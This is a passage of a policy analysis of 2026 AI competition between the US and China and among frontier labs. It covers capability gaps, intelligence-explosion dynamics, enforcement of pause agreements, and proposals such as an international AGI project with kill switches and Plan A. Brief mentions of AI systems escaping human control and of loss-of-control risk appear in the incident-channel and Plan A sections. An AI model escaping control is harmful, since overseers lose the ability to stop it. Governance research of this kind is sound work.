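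The scope of the talks widened during the year. In May the two governments set up a Board of Trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes it as "a management device" that excluded AI, advanced chips and military technology. By November the presidents were discussing AI and its military uses, while chips remained a matter for American export policy.

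The table places the year's main agreements and proposals among the four outcomes.

| Step | What the participants accepted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nothing; they asked the government for tools | Talks without obligations |
| Endorsements by four lab leaders, 12 September | A general aim; two companies also promised to admit evaluators | Talks without obligations |
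| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September | More meetings, and warnings under rules still to be written | Talks without obligations |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Safety teams and auditors, voluntarily | Talks without obligations, but with deadlines |
| US-China understanding on military AI, November | Human involvement in at least major military operations | A mutual limit in content, with no published text or verification |
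| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November | Nothing yet | A proposal for mutual limits |

None of the steps in the table amounts to sharing control. Each company admits or hires its own outside evaluators and auditors. Under the incident channel, a government could learn that a rival's system had escaped control, but it would have no right to shut that system down.

### Why the companies acted

Someone who believes a balance of power would lead AI rivals to share control could point out that the four labs whose leaders spoke up on 12 September were the biggest in the field, and that none could expect to set the pace alone. Their balance may well have been necessary, because a lab with a secure lead could have slowed down without asking anyone, and a lab far behind would have had little to offer.

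But the labs had been competing for years before that Saturday. Anthropic dropped its pause commitments in February under much the same competition, so if rivalry between near-equals explains the September call for a slower pace, it must also explain the opposite move seven months earlier. The accord also fits this explanation poorly because it included Nvidia, which mainly sells chips to the other signatories, and a pact among balanced rivals would not need their supplier.

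Alarm about AI and the politics around it changed much more between February and September. By July, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* thought their companies might be close to automating AI research. The endorsements in September came shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire public warning about AI. Midterm elections were seven weeks away, and legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. An AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), found that 64 percent of American adults held that view.

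Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Gustaf Axel Berg made a similar argument when he warned the Swedish Conservatives to concede early, while they could still get guarantees. On this reading, the companies were responding to pressure from outside their rivalry, and were bargaining with Congress and the public more than with each other.

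It is harder to tell how much of the alarm was sincere. Executives have reasons to talk about danger whether or not they believe in it. But some of their actions were costly to their businesses. Altman announced on the same Saturday that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees puts its trade secrets at some risk. Both decisions are consistent with real concern, but a company can have other reasons to postpone a share offering, and confidentiality agreements can reduce the risk to trade secrets.

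The share offerings could have made the companies either more or less willing to support a slowdown. A company about to sell shares wants to look responsible and avoid hostile laws, which would explain why it might endorse a slower pace in general terms. But it also wants to promise investors growth, and the Associated Press listed the offerings among the obstacles to slowing down. OpenAI's delay is evidence against a simple financial motive in its case. That motive is harder to dismiss for Anthropic, which filed to go public on 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's essay, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

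Pressure from the White House can explain the accord but probably not the September endorsements. The administration wanted American companies to stay ahead of China, and two days after Amodei's essay Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The companies had already called for a slower pace. When the president brought them together two weeks later, they agreed to auditors and safety teams, but the accord left out the limits on speed that Amodei had asked for. Government involvement therefore seems to have made the companies' promises more definite but less ambitious.

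Chinese companies also compete with each other, but Berkowitz saw nobody in China having a similar change of heart. Those companies faced no midterm elections and no Congress threatening to ban their products. If competition between closely matched labs were enough to make them call for a slower pace, some Chinese labs should have done so too. The comparison is weak, because Chinese companies may discuss this with their government in private, but it suggests that outside pressure is a better explanation than parity.

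### Why the governments acted

The case for parity looks better at first between the two governments. Berkowitz reads the dialogue as in part an acknowledgement that each country is a serious competitor. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told an American audience that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). DigiChina sees the institutions the two countries began building in May as a way to manage their vulnerability to each other.

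However, that vulnerability comes largely from trade. The United States needs Chinese rare earths, and China wants American chips. This may be a real balance, in which either side could hurt the other badly, but it would exist even if one country were far ahead in AI. American officials spoke of an American lead in AI and how to keep it, and in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails for that reason.

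Concern about catastrophic risks had moved AI to the top of the agenda before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Trump repeatedly dismissed such fears, while Xi took a more measured tone and insisted on human control. A president who doesn't believe in the danger can still agree to a hotline, because it requires him to give up almost nothing, but he would need a stronger reason to give China a say over American systems.

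A general improvement in relations between the two countries explains much of the rest. The AI channel was part of a package that also included lower tariffs, coal purchases, a pair of pandas and a memorandum on military crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought its working groups could stop problems from escalating. Both governments wanted a friendly summit, so they had good reason to include a modest agreement on the year's most talked-about technology.

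The 2024 Lima agreement supports this reading. In it, Biden and Xi made a similar promise about nuclear weapons while the United States had a clear technological edge and before the alarm of 2026, so an agreement of this type doesn't require parity or that alarm.

All these pressures came together within a few weeks in September, so nobody can fully separate their effects. For the companies, fear of the technology and of Congress explains the timing better than parity does. If so, their promises may weaken now that the midterm elections are over. The auditors due by 31 December will be an early test of this.

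## How long a balance lasts when capabilities grow fast

The leading American AI companies are so close in capability that their ranking can change within weeks. China's best models are several months behind them and lost ground in the autumn of 2026. If capabilities grow slowly, a six-month lag can be a minor handicap that leaves a balance of power in place, but if they grow fast, the same lag can be too large to overcome.

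### The gap at the end of 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines the results of many tests into one index. In mid-June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and OpenAI's best model scored 55. A month later, a new OpenAI model scored within one point of Fable 5. In September, on a harder version of the index that cut Fable 5's score to 50, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 53 and Meta was at 48. On 4 September, the firm ranked Google seventh among the labs, behind the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.AI.

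By December Google was level with OpenAI. Ifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先* (2026; roughly, "Why American models are ahead again") gives scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62 for both OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The three companies are near parity, at least in their released models.

The gap between the United States and China is wider, and estimates of its size differ. Epoch AI, a research institute, merges many benchmarks into one capabilities index and compares when American and Chinese models reach the same level. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes a similar comparison with its own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), has compared models' skill at cyberattacks. Some of these comparisons cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest open-weight models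 in 2026 were Chinese.

| Source | Period | Behind the leading models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 months, or 8 points, on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, in Import AI | Mid-2026 | Two open-weight Chinese models, in cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
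| Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 3 points |

The size of a lead in points doesn't always match its length in months. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points should take about seven months to close, but the measured lag was four months. Both figures can be right, because the top score jumps whenever a lab releases a better model.

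Kimi K3 changed American opinion about the AI race much more than it changed measurements of Chinese progress. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), US officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected such a strong Chinese model until early 2027. But in *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

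The gap then widened again. On 8 December, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了* (2026) (roughly, "Chinese models have all fallen out of the top ten, and the US-China AI gap has widened again") put the best Chinese model 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 4 points in January. Some of that change came from Artificial Analysis revising its index in late October. It added more software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions, and a Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world dropped sharply. The revision doesn't explain all of the change. In little more than a month, the top American score rose by 7 points and the top Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months.

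Percentages are even less useful. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record, but on many rating scales a 3 percent difference can be small or large. In a contest where people vote on models' work, Kimi K3 scored 1,679 for front-end web code and Fable 5 scored 1,631. By the usual formula for such ratings, that 3 percent difference means voters would prefer Kimi K3's work about 57 percent of the time.

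The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3 led the world in that contest, but The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that it solved about 39 percent of a set of very hard mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. For a balance of power, skill at breaking into networks matters more than skill at designing web pages, so the overall scores probably made the two countries look more equal than they were.

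Computing power is the least balanced of all. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American lab has the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. Segal's figures for May 2025 imply that the United States had only five times as much as China. The two sets of figures are a year and a half apart, and Segal's compare countries while Huxiu's compare single companies.

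### What released models leave out

Outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use. Suppose an American lab keeps each new model to itself for *a* months and a Chinese lab does so for *b* months. The real lag is then

public lag + *a* − *b*

If the public lag is seven months, and the American lab waits four months to release its model while the Chinese lab waits one, the real lag is ten months.

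The leader usually has more reasons to delay a release. Its model may be the first with some dangerous skill, and releasing it lets rivals learn from its outputs. Governments can also restrict access. When Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first in June, nobody could use it. Fortune reported that the US government had temporarily imposed export controls on Fable and a related model, Mythos, and had told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first. Chinese labs have mostly published their models' details and offered their best products cheaply, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

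Public comparisons therefore probably understate the American lead. But they could overstate it if a Chinese lab or the Chinese military had a strong model that outsiders didn't know about. Either way, the rivals would negotiate with poor information about their relative strength, as the two sides did in Poland in 1989.

### From a lag in months to a gap in power

If capability doubles every *D* months and a follower is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

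2^(*L* ÷ *D*)

| Capability doubles every | One month behind | Six months behind | Twelve months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

A follower can thus stay the same number of months behind the leader and still fall far behind in capability. At the fastest rate in the table, even companies a month apart would be unequal.

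Growth might also keep accelerating. Suppose capability is inversely proportional to the time left before some limit, so that it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. When the leader has 24 months left, a follower six months behind has 30, so the leader is 30 ÷ 24, or 1.25, times as capable. With six months left, the leader is twice as capable (12 ÷ 6), and with one month left, seven times as capable. Tom Davidson of Forethought applies similar reasoning to whole economies in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). Economies that all grow at the same steady rate keep their shares of world output, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the country that starts ahead can take a growing share.

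These ratios are meaningful only if "capability" is a quantity that can double, which points on an index are not. Epoch AI finds that its index has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models in 2024, so a six-month lag has been worth about 7 points throughout that period. The inputs to AI, however, grow exponentially. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that bigger training runs, better algorithms and improvements after training were together equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 30 each year, or by about 5.5 every six months. The same lag can therefore be expressed as 7 points or as a factor of 5.5, and neither number measures power.

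Capability matters for a balance only if it means something a rival could use against others, such as how much research its AI systems can do in a month or how likely they are to break into a defended network. Even then, the benefit may not be proportional to the capability. On the scale that UK AISI and CAISI use for cyber skill, a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of completing a task by ten. That raises a 50 percent chance to 91 percent, which could decide a conflict, but it raises a 99 percent chance only to 99.9 percent, which an attacker would hardly notice. A country with 64 times as much AI research as its rival might invent a weapon that nobody can resist, or it might only get the same weapon a few months earlier.

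### What widens gaps and what closes them

AI that does AI research could widen the gaps between rivals most, because the lab with the best model would also have the best researcher. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes explosions in which AI improves only software, software and chip design, or software, chip design and the factories that make chips. A software-only explosion needs no new factories, so it could happen within months inside one company. An explosion that needed more chips would take longer and depend on suppliers in several countries, which gives rivals more time to respond and more to bargain with.

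Philosophers disagree about how likely such explosions are. Toby Ord analysed their dynamics in a 2026 paper. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) argues that good ideas become harder to find and that bottlenecks would slow the process. If returns diminish enough, a fixed lag matters less over time. For example, if capability starts at zero and grows by the same amount each month, a leader with a six-month head start has twice its rival's capability a year after starting, but only 11 percent more after five years.

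The evidence so far is mixed. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its Claude models rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent, and that the daily output of an average OpenAI researcher's AI agents rose from half a working day's worth to 5.7 days' worth. These figures measure how much labs use AI, not how much faster they progress. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Epoch AI's straight line also counts against an explosion so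 far, though a trend in past models can't rule out a later acceleration.

The leader also has an advantage in money and chips. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 and China's was $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). If AI systems do the research, a lab with 36 times as much computing power as its rival could run many more AI researchers, even if both labs had the same model.

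Followers catch up partly by learning from the leader. One method is distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly explains part of Kimi K3's success, but nowhere near all of it. Labs also read each other's papers, and USCC credits China's open publishing with helping Chinese labs improve faster. Staff who change employers take what they know with them. The Next Web reported that the flow of AI talent to the United States had collapsed, which should help other countries keep their researchers.

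A leader can block some of this by keeping secrets. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leader and a follower. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would lengthen the time it needs to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity would lengthen it only to 13.3 months. Secrecy might therefore protect a lead better than chip controls, although Gan leaves out the cost of either policy.

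Until late 2026, the forces that close gaps between AI rivals had roughly offset the forces that widen them. China had far fewer chips than the United States, yet its models stayed about seven months behind on average. Faster growth could upset this, because copying takes time. If a lab needs three months to copy a rival's method, the rival's capability grows by a factor of 1.2 in that time if it doubles yearly, but by a factor of 8 if it doubles monthly. Stealing a finished model is much faster, so espionage would matter more to a follower as growth sped up. The follower would still need enough chips to run many copies of the model.

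Slow deployment gives followers more time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite an objection from James Fearon and others that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. A six-month lead in designing a missile shield is worth little if the shield takes ten years to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. So a lead would probably become dangerous in cyberattacks long before it did in missile defence.

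### Whether nuclear weapons would preserve the balance

In the 2025 chapter "One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution", Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. If so, two nuclear powers could stay balanced however far one led the other in AI, because the weaker one could still inflict unacceptable harm.

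An attacker many times more capable than its victim could still lose a city, because it would have to stop nearly every warhead. Suppose a country has 300 warheads, and its attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying or intercepting each one. On average, three would get through, and the chance of at least one getting through would be 95 percent. If the attacker improved to 99.9 percent, that chance would still be 26 percent.

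The calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently, but a cyberattack on the system that transmits launch orders could disable all of them at once. Rendall and colleagues count such attacks among the new threats that AI poses to nuclear forces. They also report the fear that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Nobody knows whether these things are possible. Fearon's argument is stronger because a defender can respond cheaply, for instance by moving or hiding its launchers.

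Rendall and his co-authors make a stronger reply that holds even if Fearon is right about the technology. A state may strike early in a crisis if it believes, even wrongly, that its deterrent is about to fail. A weaker state might also hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI makes mistaken beliefs more likely because states cannot count it as they count missiles by satellite, and a state may not know that an enemy is already inside its networks. Nuclear weapons could therefore preserve the balance for years but make its collapse far more destructive. A state that doubted its deterrent could instead threaten to sabotage its rival's data centres.

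Even a reliable nuclear deterrent would do little to encourage shared control. It protects a country's survival, but a threat of nuclear war over lost markets or a hacked ministry is hardly credible. A government that feels protected by its missiles also has less need for a say over its rival's AI systems. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for decades and agreed only to limit their weapons, not to share control of them. AI companies have no comparable deterrent to protect them if they fall behind.

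### What fast growth does to a signed agreement

Rivals who have agreed to a pause need to catch a cheater before it gets too far ahead. If they take three months to notice, a cheater whose capability doubles every year will be 19 percent more capable by then, one whose capability doubles every three months will be twice as capable, and one whose capability doubles every month will be eight times as capable.

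Gan shows that the problem can get worse during a pause even when both countries comply. In the model, they stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that starts to cheat after two years has 16 times as many chips as one that cheats on the first day. With the same capability gap to close, it needs only 5.7 months to catch the halted leader instead of 12, which leaves the leader less than half as long to respond.

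To see when the agreement fails, let *C* be what a country gets if both comply, *R* what it gets in a race, and *B* what it gets if it cheats and its rival does not respond in time. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the rival has *w* months to respond, so cheating succeeds with probability e^(−*mw*). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

*C* ≥ (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R* + e^(−*mw*) × *B*

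which we can rearrange to

*m* ≥ ln[(*B* − *R*) ÷ (*C* − *R*)] ÷ *w*

In Gan's example, *C* is 2.5, *R* is 1 and *B* is 3.2, so *m* must be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. So *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, and the agreement can hold only while *w* is at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Time to respond (*w*) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of complying, after monitoring costs | Can it hold? |
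|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No, a race is worth 1 |

In the main example, the agreement is sustainable for about 19 months. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, it would last 11 months. It would last about 12 months between two equally capable countries where a cheater needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, so parity does not make a pause more durable here. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement in the main example to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost prevents any agreement. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, complying becomes more valuable and the agreement lasts about 25 months.

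Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The direction of the result is more reliable, but it depends on computing power continuing to grow. If a pact also froze the number of chips, the response time in the model would stay constant. Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

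The threat to resume the race must also be believable, so a danger great enough to make both sides want a pause can make the pause harder to enforce. In one of Gan's scenarios, a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A leader that discovers cheating at the start would rather keep waiting than race, so the follower has nothing to fear. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. The agreement can then hold only from month 6 to month 10.

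Agreements to share control would have a different weakness, because they usually fix each party's share. Suppose two countries six months apart divide the votes in a joint project according to capability. If capability doubles yearly, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the other country and gets 59 percent of the votes. If growth then speeds up until capability doubles every three months, a country with a six-month lead outside the project would be 4 times as capable, and the same rule would give it 80 percent. The leader would then be tempted to leave or demand new terms, which is another case of the commitment problem. Japan became dissatisfied with its naval ratio after about a decade, but AI rivals might become dissatisfied with their shares within months.

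Institutions would struggle to revise the terms of a power-sharing agreement fast enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, with the Cuban missile crisis over in 31 hours. They argue that technology could speed up like that, but people would still need to think, negotiate and sleep. They conclude that such agreements are feasible only if rivals work on them before an intelligence explosion starts. But *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* points out that the changes that make an early agreement most valuable also make it hardest to write, because nobody knows what those changes will bring.

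Rivals could agree on a procedure for adjusting shares instead of setting them permanently. Intelsat's founders did this when they promised to renegotiate their terms, but the new treaty took effect three years late. If capability doubled every three months, it would grow about 4,000-fold over three years.

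## Proposals for joint projects and mutual limits

Researchers have drawn up detailed proposals for AI rivals to share control or limit what they build, and few of these rely on an existing balance of power. MacAskill would merge the American effort with those of weaker allies, in a project called Intelsat for AGI. Nick Bostrom, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, would let foreigners buy shares in American AI companies. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States deliberately let China catch up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that would halt work on superintelligence in both countries. Only deterrence by sabotage needs the rivals to be balanced already, and they must be balanced in how much damage each can do rather than in how good their AI is.

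| Proposal | Members | Who decides | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States and eight allies, others later | The United States alone on most questions | Replaces it with one dominant project |
| Open global investment | Shareholders anywhere | Company boards and voting shareholders, under the host country's laws | Does not need one |
| Plan A | The United States and China, then others | Each government, for its own companies | Creates one |
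| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible | A council that starts with two members | Stops the contest |
| Deterrence by sabotage | None | Each state for itself | Relies on one |

### One project with a dominant member

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip industry. China could join later as an ordinary member, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier.

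Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. But the project would gain at least a temporary monopoly, and could slow down or pause for a few months at dangerous moments without losing its lead.

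Members would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that follow the project's rules on training, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent to newcomers. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the system and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would therefore have to agree, so any four allies could block the United States.

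The allies' protection depends heavily on that second requirement, the founders' consent. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have at least 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5 percent, and would pass the two-thirds test by itself. The treaty text that MacAskill appends includes only the two-thirds test, so allies negotiating such a treaty would need to add the consent requirement.

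The allies would also get physical safeguards. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down with kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and six founders would have to cooperate to unlock the weights. Members would need the project's permission and oversight to train a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ operations. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade, while non-members that followed them would get a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

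The allies would join because they are weaker than the United States. If the United States built AGI alone, they would have little control over it and might lose all their power. As in the bargaining examples, an underdog in that position should accept a small share. The eight allies would own less than 2 percent each on average. They have some leverage, since they could withhold chipmaking equipment or threaten to sell it to China. The United States would also gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. MacAskill thinks the allies' threats might not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking the United States to give up so little.

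Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over only a few decisions. This still shares control, and it doesn't require a balance of power between the members. The kill switches are meant to create such a balance inside the project, since the other members would find it hard to ignore a small country that can turn everything off. The design reduces the commitment problem but doesn't remove it, because the United States might be able to disable the switches or seize the data centres on its own territory once it had AGI.

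MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong. He calls the note work in progress, and Forethought does not plan to continue this line of research. The main worries about the project are that its decisions would be slow and bureaucratic and that one organisation would hold too much power. The founding terms would be temporary, with a permanent treaty due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In a fast takeoff, five years could be far too long. China might also stay out, and the project would then be one side of a race.

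### Buying a share

Foreigners can already own part of many companies that build AI or supply its developers. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests extending this arrangement instead of founding a new international body. Investors from around the world, including the governments of rival states, would buy shares in one or more AGI companies, with each country's holding perhaps capped at 20 percent. The host government, probably the American one, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell.

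Foreign investors would rely mainly on property law and on the many powerful people who would lose money if the government broke its word. Companies could also put data centres in other countries, whose governments could seize them if the United States went back on its promises. The design includes no inspections, although governments could add them by treaty.

A rival could own many shares and still have little control. Bostrom gives the example of three classes of shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Suppose that 1 percent of a company's shares carry 1,000 votes each and the rest carry one. A country that owned 20 percent of the company, all in one-vote shares, would get a fifth of the profits but only 1.8 percent of the votes (20 ÷ 1,099). Bostrom would prefer to spread voting rights widely, but might reserve the classes with more votes for founders and for citizens of countries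 that accept a common framework for responsible AI.

Bostrom is not very confident in the model and presents it as an option to compare with others. Shareholding today is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, partly because the United States could still refuse to sell them its best systems. Owning shares might make them hurry a little less. Bostrom can imagine a rival stepping back and relying on its shares if everyone could see that a race would probably be fatal, but the rival would then be acting mainly out of fear of the technology.

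### Plan A and the deliberate tie

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a story about what governments should do, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to ban rapid intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the aim as "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely".

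The deal would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that each government would regulate its own companies, which would publish how they train their models. Without secrets or a sudden acceleration, other companies and countries would catch up. This idea is partly supported by Gan's model, in which labs that immediately share every discovery have no lead to race for.

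China would gain most from catching up. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China would accept an "enforced tie" because it is currently losing. According to Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States has 80 percent of the world's computing power before the deal and China has 8 percent. By 2040 their shares are 35 and 20 percent, so the United States goes from having ten times as much as China to less than twice as much.

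Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that American leaders would reject a deal that let China catch up, while Chinese leaders would see a deal that preserved the American lead as an attempt to contain China. Checking compliance cannot help if no division of power is acceptable to both countries.

Whether any division is acceptable depends on how dangerous the rivals think a race would be. In the earlier example, where a share of power is worth its square root, half of all power is worth about 0.71. Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent, which reduces the value of an equal split to 0.85 × 0.71, or about 0.60. Even an American government certain to win a race would prefer the split if it put the risk of catastrophe in a race above 40 percent. Kokotajlo thinks losing control of AI is more likely than not in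 a race. But if the government put the risk at 20 percent, it would prefer the split only if its chance of winning was below about 75 percent.

China might not want the deal either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, questions whether Chinese leaders would accept such intrusive inspections to escape a lag of about eight months, when their country leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind usually wants one. This reply largely supports the claim about balance, because if only the side that is behind wants a deal, the two are most likely to agree when neither knows which is ahead.

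To check compliance, both governments would track new chips from the factory and trace existing ones through satellite images, electricity use and sales records. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Each side would then inspect the other's data centres. Kokotajlo thinks the monitoring equipment would add at most about 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. Friedman notes, however, that by the project's own assessment, much of the necessary technology does not exist yet or is behind schedule.

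The plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the method but Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents shout at each other until Xi gives in. According to the critique, international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining, and any procedure acceptable to one side would probably be unacceptable to the other. Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better idea, and still thought openness without a voting system was much safer than the present situation.

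### Enforcement by destroying data centres

Under Plan A, a country that cheated would lose its data centres. The United States would build new ones in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. In Davidson's account, the chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending encrypted messages that allowed them to continue. This would be a very crude form of shared control, since each country could shut down nearly all of the other's AI but could not vote on any particular project.

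Davidson worries that if the deal fails, an intelligence explosion would happen much faster than it would have in 2030. Under the deal, companies would stop improving their software in about 2030 but keep adding chips, so total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about 15 days (365 ÷ 25) in 2033 and about 14 hours (365 ÷ 625 days) in 2040, too little time for a government that needs two days to decide how to respond.

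The threat may not be credible even if governments can act in time. In a nuclear standoff, fear of retaliation keeps each country from attacking. Here the same fear would protect a country that cheated. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race. Attacking would also leave China further behind, because both countries would keep their older chips in storage, where the American advantage is still ten to one. So China would carry out the threat only if it feared a rapid explosion more than losing most of its AI industry and falling behind.

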